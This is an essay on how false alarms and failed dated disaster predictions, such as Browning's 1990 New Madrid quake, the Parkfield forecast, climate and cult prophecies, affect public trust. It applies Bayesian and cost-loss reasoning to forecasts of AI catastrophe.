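Most road managers can only choose whether to salt, but many people facing a disaster can choose how much to spend on protection. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in this kind of spending. In July 2020 they recruited 2,000 UK residents to play an online game with ten seasons. In each season, participants would lose 500 points if extreme weather struck and they had no protection. They were paid for one randomly chosen season, at £1 per 100 points.

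Before each season, participants saw a probability of extreme weather, and a warning if it was 60% or more. They then stated the most they would pay for full protection. The computer set the price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought protection at that price. Since offers can't change the price, people do best by stating what protection is worth to them.

The researchers gave each participant one of three forecast systems without saying how accurate it was. About a quarter of the accurate system's warnings were false, compared with 58% of the second system's, because the second showed many low risks as high. The third system missed many extreme seasons. In season ten everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups had to come from their experience in the first nine seasons.

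After a warning in season ten, participants who had used the accurate system offered an average of 330 points for protection, and those who had experienced many false alarms offered 305. This cry-wolf effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants who had seen many missed disasters offered 349 points. If an agency warns less often to protect its credibility, people might therefore spend more on protection, but only after suffering avoidable losses.

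False alarms had a lasting effect. Those in the first three seasons reduced the final offers about as much as those in the last three, although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. In an earlier salting experiment by LeClerc, participants who began with a run of large forecast errors also did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

Even so, the stated probability affected the offers more than the forecaster's record did. People in all three groups offered more when the probability was higher. Those who had seen many false alarms had learned to discount warnings, but they still took 85% more seriously than 60%, and they reacted to an increase about as strongly as those who had seen accurate forecasts.

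Both experiments also narrow down the possible explanations. All of LeClerc and Joslyn's groups went through the same 18 freezing nights, and all three groups of UK participants saw extreme weather in about half of their seasons, so the people who received more false alarms had not learned that the event was rarer. They also had no obvious reason to suspect a computer forecast of lying. Participants most likely concluded that the source was inaccurate, though the students may also have resented paying for unnecessary salt.

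Habituation remains a possible explanation, because in both experiments the groups with more false alarms also received more warnings. To rule it out, researchers would have to give every group the same number of warnings and vary only how many came true. Neither team tested how participants treat a new forecaster or a new hazard, so we can only guess whether distrust of one AI forecaster spreads to others.

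### Tired of warnings before the fires start

Australians in fire-prone areas hear about bushfires repeatedly, but a major disaster comes only once every ten or twenty years. After two rounds of interviews, Mackie designed a questionnaire to measure warning fatigue and used it to follow residents through the fire season from November 2011 to April 2012. Her measure combines five components: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. A high total therefore doesn't show whether someone is tired of false alarms or just of hearing about fires.

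The timing of residents' fatigue is more informative. It was highest at the start of the season and then declined, according to Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, a summary of Mackie's research. If false alarms during the season had been causing the fatigue, it should have grown from month to month. Mackie suggests that the media had talked so much about the coming fires during the winter that people were tired of the subject before the first official warning. None of the new season's warnings could have proved false by then, though residents may have remembered false alarms from earlier years.

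Her explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because she had no comparison group of residents who had missed the winter coverage. Also, people who say they are sick of warnings may still leave when they smell smoke.

Mackie argues that people respond differently to disasters with a "prolonged lead time", which they hear about months or years in advance without knowing when the disaster will strike or how bad it will be. AI catastrophe resembles these disasters more than it resembles a tornado. If she is right about the winter coverage, even forecasters who never name a year could tire the public.

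### Does it help to explain a false alarm?

In the briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie claims that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before, but gives no figures to support this. Breznitz's earlier book has a chapter on attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms. LeClerc also cites research on warning systems for drivers, in which Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin linked tolerance of false alarms to the ability to recognise their cause.

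In one salting experiment, LeClerc explained to some participants how the program produced its advice and why following it would benefit them in the long run. Some read an analytical explanation and others read a story. Neither version increased trust in the advice or improved decisions. But he was explaining a general policy, not telling people afterwards why a particular alarm was false.

An explanation probably helps only if it makes the warning look reasonable, for example that a funnel cloud formed but never touched down. The residents of Carnation also got a clear explanation, but it was that workers had set off the siren by mistake, which could happen again. Likewise, an AI forecaster who traces a missed date to an unforeseeable chip shortage might keep more credibility than one who finds an error in the original calculation.

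### How far the results apply to AI forecasts

People in these experiments had many chances to judge the source. The students made 60 decisions, and the UK participants finished all ten seasons in about ten minutes. Someone who heard in 2025 that superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027 has to wait years to see whether that one prediction comes true.

People with so little experience of their own may rely more on what others tell them. Nautilus reports that after the false missile alert in Hawaii, neighbours conferred in their driveways and messaged each other online to work out whether the threat was real. The students and the UK participants made their decisions alone at a computer, so nobody could persuade them that the forecaster was a fraud or that the last false alarm had been a reasonable mistake.

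The stakes were also small. LeClerc paid students $3 for reaching a target, plus small bonuses, and the UK participants could lose at most £5. They could all try ignoring a forecast without risking much, so the cry-wolf effect might be weaker when people's lives are at risk. On the other hand, precautions in the experiments were cheap, while a deliberate slowdown of AI could cost companies billions of dollars. That would give them a strong incentive to cite any missed date against the next warning.

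Finally, the participants had no history with the forecaster. None had recommended the forecaster to friends or changed career because of a warning, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how committed believers react when a predicted date passes.

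## What happens to trust when a predicted disaster date passes?

Dated AI warnings are more like predictions of a single disaster on a named date than like tornado alerts or frost forecasts. Researchers have seldom measured trust before and after such a date, and most of the evidence is about what people bought, said and stopped doing.

### An earthquake due on 3 December 1990

Iben Browning was a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology. In talks and in his newsletter, he predicted a damaging earthquake around 3 December 1990 in the New Madrid seismic zone, which includes parts of Missouri, Tennessee and three other states. He thought the Moon and Sun would pull unusually hard on the Earth's crust that week and could set off a fault already under strain. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues,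 1993) reports that the pull was only 0.6% stronger than a peak in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964. No significant earthquake happened on either date.

Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction. Robert Herrmann of St. Louis University, who later co-wrote the account above, called it "alarmist and irresponsible" in January 1990. Many officials and journalists took the prediction seriously anyway, largely because of David Stewart, who directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University and had recently been executive director of the central states' earthquake consortium. In June 1990 he sent seismologists and officials a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record, which Browning said included predicting the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens and the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch used the memo for an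 article headlined "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and newspapers across the region repeated the story. Stewart later said he didn't necessarily agree with Browning and only wanted people to examine his method.

The national council that evaluates earthquake predictions could have answered Stewart early. The consortium asked it for an evaluation in May, but the council declined because it thought the prediction scientifically insignificant. It had treated most of the 300 predictions received since 1977 the same way. The US Geological Survey (USGS) did not request a full evaluation until 20 September, two months after the Post-Dispatch article.

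By then residents were preparing on a large scale. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance, and a Red Cross chapter near St. Louis used up almost all of its 230,000 preparedness guides. The National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas held drills. On 3 December, school closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri pupils at home, and about 30 television and radio vans waited in the small town of New Madrid. The predicted earthquake did not occur. The next day the Los Angeles Times, in *It's Party Time for Those Unshaken by Quake Alert* (1990), joked that the Mississippi would overflow when everyone poured out their stored water.

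Some of Browning's claims failed more clearly than others. He gave the New Madrid earthquake a 50% chance, so a week without one was unsurprising. But he gave similar chances to earthquakes in Tokyo and on California's Hayward fault at about the same time. According to Stewart's memo, he put the chance of at least one of the three at 87%, and was virtually certain that a major earthquake would strike somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north. Spence and colleagues point out that no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December, so his most confident claim was plainly wrong.

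In a videotaped interview, Browning put the chance of a New Madrid earthquake at 50%, but a newspaper advertisement for the tape gave the date without the odds. Stating the odds did little to protect his reputation. *30 Years Later* (2020), a feature by the Missouri radio station KBIA, has "False New Madrid Earthquake Prediction" in its title, and one listener remembered the "hysteria" from first grade. An AI forecaster who gives a date a 50% chance can expect many people to remember only the date.

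### Did people stop preparing for earthquakes?

Concluding that New Madrid was safe would have been dangerous for residents. Three of the largest earthquakes ever known in the middle of a continent struck there in the winter of 1811–12. At the time of Browning's prediction, seismologists estimated a roughly 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within the next 15 to 30 years, but they did not predict a specific day.

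State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before the predicted date of 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. Concern may have fallen less than the drop suggests, because people who had just bought a policy had no reason to apply again. Without a figure from before the scare, we also can't tell whether 50 a day was below normal. The share of new customers who renewed their policies a year later would be a better measure.

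Some of the effect on preparedness may have been good. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas credits Browning with making people in the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. This is plausible, because a family that has read a preparedness guide and strapped down its water heater is safer whatever it thinks of Browning. But the entry gives no figures, and Spence and colleagues listed the long-term gains and losses for preparedness among the questions that still needed study.

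The episode could also have affected trust in seismologists, even though they had opposed the prediction. Residents who knew this had good reason to trust them more afterwards, but those who had seen Stewart introduced as an earthquake expert might have concluded that earthquake experts can't be trusted. Martello, in *Seismologists Grumble About 'Quack' Quake Predictions*, quotes the geologist Max Wyss as saying that some seismologists were very angry with the news media.

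The people who give early dates for superintelligence include researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies. If their dates fail, other researchers will find it harder to disown them as outsiders.

### Parkfield: an official forecast that missed its window

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a small community on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was 22 years, which suggested the next would come around 1988. In 1985 the seismologists Bakun and Lindh published a forecast centred on that year, with a 95% chance of an earthquake by the end of 1992 (some accounts say 1993). According to the USGS's *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), it was the first earthquake prediction the national council had approved. The USGS and the state of California then installed instruments throughout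 the area to record the expected earthquake.

The window closed without an earthquake. A working group of the national council explained why in *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (USGS, 1994). Bakun and Lindh had assumed that strain builds up at a constant rate and that each earthquake breaks the same patch of the fault in the same way. These assumptions let them exclude the 1934 earthquake, which came only 12 years after the previous one. The remaining dates looked very regular, so the forecast window was narrow. A cruder method would have used the shortest and longest gaps on record, 12 and 32 years, to forecast the next earthquake at any time between 1978 and 1998.

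The working group concluded that the forecast should have allowed for the chance that the model itself was wrong. Suppose Bakun and Lindh had been 70% sure of their model, and had thought that if it was wrong, the chance of an earthquake was 10% a year, or about 57% over eight years. The overall forecast would then have been 0.7 × 95% plus 0.3 × 57%, or about 84%. That is still a confident forecast, but it puts the chance of a miss at 16% instead of 5%. AI forecasters who extrapolate a trend in AI capabilities face the same choice between the probability their model gives and the lower one they should hold after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

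A smaller false alarm came in October 1992, just before the window closed. A moderate earthquake near Parkfield triggered the highest alert level, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. State officials alerted the local authorities in less than an hour. When the three days passed without the expected earthquake, they announced the end of the alert at a news conference. The seven counties involved responded very favourably, and their later reports contained no substantial complaint.

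The county officials' reaction isn't a measure of public trust, however, because they had a written plan for such an alert and several of them wanted the practice. Parkfield also has few residents, whom the working group described as relaxed about moderate earthquakes, so a false alarm there does little harm. The group complained that the narrow window had led people to think the whole experiment had "failed". It recommended funding research on the social effects of false alarms, which suggests nobody had yet studied them properly at Parkfield.

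The group still thought Parkfield was the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake, and most estimates now put the chance at about 10% a year. The USGS kept the instruments running. An earthquake of magnitude 6.0 struck on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the last one. At 10% a year, the chance of waiting at least that long after the end of 1992 was about 29%, so the timing was reasonably consistent with the revised forecast.

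Seismologists disagree about how the late earthquake reflects on the original forecast. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, call the prediction unsuccessful. They argue that the 2004 earthquake, besides being late, differed in character from the one predicted and was no more than chance would lead one to expect. By contrast, *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* presents the event as a success for a two-decade project to record it. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, add that scientists had never before had such a dense network around a large earthquake. Bakun had co-written the original forecast, so he had an interest in a favourable verdict, but the recordings are valuable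 regardless of the missed date.

These judgements are compatible because the forecasters were right about the place but wrong about the time, and they had chosen a project that would be useful even if the earthquake came late. Someone who expects dangerous AI by 2027 could likewise build tests or security measures that would still be useful in 2035.

The USGS kept the cooperation of California and its counties after its Parkfield prediction failed, while Browning was ridiculed. Judged only by stated probabilities, the USGS's miss was far worse and should have damaged trust more, at 95% compared with 50% for Browning's headline claim. The USGS had published its reasoning, submitted it to review and admitted the error, which probably helped. But the two cases differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered. For example, Browning's prediction disrupted life in several states, while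 the Parkfield prediction inconvenienced hardly anyone.

### Seventy-nine climate catastrophes

Browning and the Parkfield seismologists each had one prominent failure. Warnings of climate catastrophe are more like the growing collection of AI warnings, because they have come from many people over half a century. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of a climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 of them (61%) had passed, and Fischbeck describes all 48 as wrong. These figures come from *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a press release from Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers work.

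About 43% of the 79 forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in less than half of theirs. But Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence, measured by search results. They suggest that the media may prefer non-scientists because they sound certain, rather than out of hostility to science.

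Fame may also help explain the search results. The non-scientists in the collection include Prince Charles, whose statements attract attention however he words them. If famous people are also less likely to mention uncertainty, their fame could account for much of the link. Testing this would require comparing cautious and confident forecasts by equally famous people.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that the predicted catastrophe stayed about 20 years away. Forecasts made before 2000 looked an average of 22 years ahead, and later ones looked 21 years ahead. These averages combine different forecasters, most of whom may have given only one date, so they don't show that individuals kept postponing their deadlines. Many of the deadlines were also shorter than average. Only 11 of the forecasts date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 expired ones were made later. More than half of the 68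 later forecasts therefore gave the world about 20 years or less.

Rode and Fischbeck catalogued forecasts but did not measure trust, which is the main limitation of their work as evidence about credibility. Rode says that a string of failures "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science", and Fischbeck compares the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. To test these reasonable hypotheses, researchers would need to know who had heard the failed forecasts, and whether those people trusted climate science less afterwards than similar people who hadn't. Rode and Fischbeck also suspect that climate scientists damage their credibility by trying to appear unanimous, and testing that would require the same kind of evidence.

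They propose a specific way that trust is lost. A climate forecast may be sound about physical changes, such as a rise in sea level, while its prediction of social collapse depends on how people adapt. If a forecaster joins the two for dramatic effect and the collapse doesn't come, the public may unfairly doubt the physical forecast too. Similarly, a forecaster could be right about how fast AI improves and wrong that it will kill people, and listeners who heard both claims together might reject both.

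### Paul Ehrlich's repeated warnings

Rode and Fischbeck single out Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, as a serial failed forecaster. According to *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Palladium's sceptical history of predictions that technology will destroy civilisation, Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* popularised the theory that overpopulation would cause mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s. The collapse didn't come, and food is now far more abundant. Rode says that Ehrlich has been predicting environmental collapse since 1970 and has described some of his predictions as having "near certainty".

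One defence of such warnings is that they describe what will happen if people carry on as before. Farmers, governments and parents can all change their behaviour, and an alarming book may be one of the reasons they do. Palladium itself gives the example of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that industrial pollution would make the world uninhabitable. During the 1970s, most wealthy countries required industry to filter and treat its waste. If the warnings contributed to those laws, it would be unfair to fault the people who gave the warnings because rivers became cleaner.

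The defence that a warning helped prevent the disaster works better for a conditional warning than for a nearly certain one. Someone who is almost sure of a famine must also be almost sure that nobody will prevent it, so a successful rescue still shows that they were overconfident. A defender of Ehrlich would also need evidence that his warnings helped prevent the famine. If farmers would have grown the extra food anyway, he was wrong about how much they would produce.

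Ehrlich's failed dates may have hurt his credibility, but they did not end his influence. According to Palladium, he later became one of the chief organisers of the campaign to publicise nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause a famine. A simple cry-wolf account doesn't easily explain this, though he may have lost one audience while keeping another.

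### Did Dorothy Martin's followers become more committed?

The best-known claim about failed predictions is that they can strengthen belief. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover, along with several paid observers, and published their account, *When Prophecy Fails*, in 1956.

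In their version, the group had made little effort to recruit before the date. When no saucer came, Martin announced a new message saying that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group then contacted the newspapers it had avoided. Festinger and his colleagues argued that people who have invested heavily in a belief, and have fellow believers to support them, will try to convince others when events contradict it. Each new convert makes the belief seem more reasonable, which eases the discomfort of having been wrong, a discomfort Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

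Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses the researchers' recently unsealed notes to dispute nearly all of this. According to the notes, the group recruited energetically before the date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, once worked hard with others to persuade five visiting teenage boys that they were among the chosen. Kelly also found letters by Laughead announcing the prophecy in a UFO magazine in September and October 1954, although *When Prophecy Fails* claims that no publication had printed the first one. If the group was already recruiting, its calls to newspapers after the date were hardly a new effort to win converts.

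The researchers also influenced the outcome. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, Riecken pressed the group to admit the failure, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, when Riecken pleaded for help, gave a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Nobody can know what the group would have done without Riecken.

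Kelly makes a strong case about the recruiting and the interference. His claim that the believers quickly gave up the prophecy is more debatable. As evidence that Martin recanted, he cites an interview in which she said she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead told the same magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". These remarks could be retreats, but they could also be reinterpretations that let the speakers avoid admitting a mistake. Martin's later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prediction in any of them. Yet she went on channelling messages from extraterrestrials for the rest of her life, so she seems to have dropped the date but kept the beliefs that had produced it.

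Other researchers who studied groups after failed prophecies mostly did not find a surge in recruiting. Kelly reports that Hardyck and Braden saw none in a Pentecostal group in 1962. Balch and colleagues reported in 1983 that a failed prediction had left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found less recruiting after failed dates. Two influential reviews, by Melton in 1985 and Dawson in 1999, nevertheless concluded that many groups survive. In a separate paper, Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier for researchers to find than extinct ones, and that two of the five groups Melton cited as survivors had broken up immediately.

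A group can also look more committed without any member changing their mind, if the doubters leave. Of the 33 people who attended Martin's group's meetings in East Lansing, *When Prophecy Fails* counted 8 as heavily committed, 7 as somewhat doubtful and 18 as hardly members at all. If the other 25 had left after the failure, the group's average conviction would have risen sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described a similar process in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, notes that he relied on the 1956 book, so Kelly's findings weaken his example. But average conviction still rises whenever less committed members leave, so a survey of an AI safety group after a missed date would have to include the people who had left to avoid this effect.

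### Followers, the public and opponents

The audiences in these cases have very different amounts at stake. Committed followers have often given something up. Laughead had lost his job at a university health centre over his beliefs, and on the night of the failure he told Riecken, "I've cut every bridge." Such a loss gives a person a strong motive to save the belief, but also makes the failure hard to ignore. The evidence from religious groups suggests that many leave and some keep the wider belief without the date. Someone who changed career because of a forecast for 2027 might do either.

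Most members of the public have invested much less. Probably few people in Missouri had any opinion of Browning before 1990, so they had little trust in him to lose. They could laugh at the failed date, pour away the water they had stored and stop thinking about earthquakes. The greater risk may be that they lose interest in the danger, and asking people whether they trust the forecaster would not reveal this.

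Opponents expected the prediction to fail, so they may not change their minds, but they gain an example to use in persuading others. A Palladium article lists AI last in a long series of fears that includes nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. The article concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should assess separately. But readers who accept the pattern may still hold Ehrlich's failed famine prediction against an AI researcher who has never made a dated prediction.

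People who share a forecaster's general outlook can also turn against them. A popular Detroit psychic, who also believed in extraterrestrial messages, had warned against relying on any particular date for the flood. When she held an important séance in early 1955, according to Kelly, one of the undercover observers was not invited because that observer was close to the Laugheads.

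## How much should a missed date lower trust in the forecaster?

Followers, bystanders and opponents reacted very differently to these failures. To judge who overreacted, we need a standard for how far trust should fall, and probability theory supplies one. The drop should depend mainly on how confident the forecaster was, how much the listener trusted them beforehand, and what the listener thinks is true if the forecaster is wrong.

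### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule describes how to revise beliefs when new evidence arrives. You multiply how strongly you believed each possible explanation by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose a listener has two explanations for a forecaster's warning. Either she is calibrated (C), so the true chance of the event is whatever she says it is, or she is an alarmist (A) and the true chance is only 1%. The date passes and nothing happens (N). In symbols, where P(C | N) means the probability of C given N, the rule is:

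P(C | N) = P(N | C) × P(C) / [P(N | C) × P(C) + P(N | A) × P(A)]

Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be calibrated or an alarmist, and the forecaster gave the event a 10% chance. If she is calibrated, the chance of nothing happening was 90%. If she is an alarmist, it was 99%. After nothing happens, the probability that she is calibrated is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 48%, so the listener should trust her almost as much as before. The same calculation gives a much larger fall in trust for bolder claims.

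| Chance the forecaster gave | Belief in her calibration if nothing happens | Belief in her calibration if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

Trust in a forecaster who claimed 100% certainty would drop to zero. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on inductive reasoning, similarly distinguishes universal claims, which a single failure refutes, from probabilistic ones, which it only weakens. The paper gives a formula for a record with one failure, assuming that every success rate is equally plausible at the start. Under that assumption, a forecaster who has been right nine times out of ten has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of being right next time, compared with 92% if she had been right all ten times.

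Failed low-probability claims add up. After five independent 10% claims fail, belief that the forecaster is calibrated falls to about 38%, and it takes about 24 such failures to lower it as much as one failed 90% claim. But the claims have to concern separate events. If five forecasters each give a 10% chance to the same catastrophe in the same year, its failure to occur is one piece of evidence, and belief in each forecaster's calibration should fall only to 48%.

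### The same miss, judged by different listeners

How far a missed date should lower trust depends a good deal on how much the listener trusted the forecaster beforehand. A follower who was 90% sure that she was calibrated should still be 48% sure after a prediction she made with 90% confidence fails. An opponent who was only 10% sure should end at about 1%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so a follower who keeps some trust after a failure isn't necessarily rationalising, though one whose trust doesn't change at all is.

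The choice of rival explanation matters just as much. The example's 1% figure implies that the forecaster is either exactly right or nearly worthless, but real experts tend to fall in between. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades testing experts' political predictions, says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that events that experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Suppose the listener is split evenly between "her 90% means 90%" and "her 90% means 70%". When the event doesn't happen, the listener's belief that she is calibrated falls from 50% to 25%. But the listener should still give her next 90% warning a 75% chance of coming true, down only from 80%. Evidence that a forecaster is overconfident is therefore a much stronger reason to adjust her numbers down than to stop listening to her.

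In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use his book as grounds for ignoring what experts said about Brexit. He also says that when several advisers put a probability at 70% for different reasons, the combined estimate should usually be higher than 70%. The same reasoning implies that AI forecasters who extrapolate the same trend are relying on a single argument, and if it fails, it fails for all of them. A forecaster who reached a similar date by a different argument should lose less trust.

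### The danger that remains

After a miss, trust in the forecaster and the size of the danger can move in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% in 2027 and 40% in 2028–2032, with the other 30% on "later or never". If 2027 passes without one, the remaining 70 points have to be scaled up to 100. By the forecaster's own figures, the chance of a catastrophe in 2028–2032 then rises from 40% to 57%, and "later or never" rises to 43%. The chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2032 has nonetheless dropped from 70% to 57%.

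*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates the same pattern with a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. If the first four drawers are empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. With one drawer left, both chances are 33%. In another example, police searching a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner are right to grow more alert at each door, even though he becomes less likely to be in the neighbourhood.

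These figures assume that the forecaster's original distribution was sound, and a listener may doubt that. Say he gives it a 50% chance of being right and, if it's wrong, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% in 2027 and 5% in 2028–2032. Before 2027, his overall probability for 2028–2032 is 22.5%. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, his trust in the forecaster drops from 50% to 41%, but his probability for 2028–2032 rises to about 27%. In general, if the only news is that the first catastrophe hasn't happened yet, the chance that it comes in any particular later period can't go down, because the probability he had assigned to 2027 is divided among the remaining possibilities.

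The listener will also have learned other things during the year. If AI progress stalled in 2027, he could reasonably lower every later figure, and if it sped up he might raise them all. This evidence would probably matter more than the missed date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly wrote in November 2026 that past predictive failures are not what matters, and that "What matters is what happens next." He advises against any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows or that collapses if 2027 is uneventful. That is sensible advice about planning, but past failures do matter to anyone deciding whose forecast to believe.

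A listener who has stopped believing a forecaster also needs another estimate of the risk. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that readers of reassuring reports should allow for the chance that the argument is flawed, an allowance the Parkfield forecast lacked. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, its argument is probably far more likely than that to contain a hidden mistake. Alarming forecasts need the same allowance, but a flaw in their argument removes the reason for the stated number without making the danger zero.

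### When most warnings should be false

A calibrated forecaster can give useful warnings that nearly always turn out to be false. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not an event happens, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the event has probability p, the expected loss without the precaution is pL, so the precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Warnings issued just above that threshold are false about 95% of the time but still worth acting on.

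Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's villagers. Six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 when they run up the hill, so responding to a call costs $60. A wolf would take about three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, so as many as 90% of his calls could be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

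The false alarm ratio for a whole set of warnings will normally be lower than the ratio for warnings right at the threshold, since many warnings will be for more likely events. If every probability from 0 to 100% came up equally often, a forecaster who warned whenever the probability was at least 5% would have a false alarm ratio of about 48%.

A forum post called *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* retells the fable with a boy who states his odds. When no wolf appears, the villagers say he claimed there was one and call him an alarmist. By the second day, some of them stay in bed. If they had initially thought a daily chance of 5% and one of 1% equally likely, two days without a wolf should have lowered their confidence in the boy's figure from 50% to 48%. Twenty such days could justify lowering it to about 30%.

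The cost-loss rule also shows how discredited a forecaster has to be before people can safely ignore her. Suppose the listener whose belief in her calibration fell to 9% after a failed 90% claim now hears her give a 90% warning about a new event. His estimate should be 9% of 90% plus 91% of 1%, or about 9%. If the precaution is worth taking above 5%, he should still take it. A second failure would lower his estimate for a third such warning to about 2%, and he could then ignore it. These numbers are generous to her because he started with a 50% belief in her calibration. If he had given a stranger only a 1% chance of being calibrated, even her first 90% warning would not have moved him to act, which gives some protection against people who would exaggerate to get attention.

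AI precautions are harder to evaluate than a run up the hill. They may only partly work. If a slowdown would prevent only half of the expected loss, the probability needed to justify it doubles, from 5% to 10% in the example. People also disagree about how large the downsides are, and the company that would lose revenue isn't the only one exposed to the danger. Two people who both accept a 10% forecast can therefore disagree about acting on it without either distrusting the forecaster.

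### Audiences that tolerate few false alarms

Real audiences may stop complying long before the cost-loss rule implies they should. Roulston and Smith therefore add to the model a compliance rate that rises as the forecaster raises the threshold for warning and so issues fewer false alarms. In the simplest version, the compliance rate equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 30% persuades 30% of people. If the precaution costs very little and all probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%, although the ordinary rule would put it close to zero. They note that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

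Raising the threshold can help a lot with a moderately intolerant audience. In one of their cases, the precaution costs 1% of the loss, so the ordinary threshold is 1%. By their formula, about 40% of people would comply at that threshold. Raising it to 30% would increase compliance to about 79% and cut the average cost to society by more than half.

This result doesn't clearly favour AI forecasters who keep quiet until they are nearly sure. The saving falls below 5% when high-probability forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms, because such people respond only to near-certainty, which the forecaster can seldom offer. That could easily be true of warnings about AI catastrophe. The model also averages over many warnings, but if a forecaster stays silent about a 20% chance of extinction, there may be no later warnings to average over. Roulston and Smith also assumed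 a formula for compliance instead of measuring it, and they say that the true relationship is poorly understood. In the road-salting experiment, warning less often soon stopped improving compliance.

They recommend publishing probabilities and letting people apply their own thresholds. A forecaster who just shouts "wolf" has already guessed what the villagers stand to lose and how many false alarms they will put up with. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people who saw quantitative risk information made better decisions than people who saw only a best guess, but still fell short of the best possible results.

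### Warnings that keep coming too early

In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander defends people who have warned several times about something that hasn't happened yet. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher, and is apparently wrong again at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that when something is going to happen eventually, a warning that it might happen now hasn't failed just because it came early.

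He is right that the patient overestimates how much he has learned. Each dose is larger than any he has tried, so surviving 500 mg is weak evidence about 1,000 mg. The doctor also said only that harm "might" occur, so by Bayes' rule its absence should lower trust in the doctor very little. Likewise, if the danger of AI depends on its capability, a year without disaster from a weak system is poor evidence about the safety of a much stronger one.

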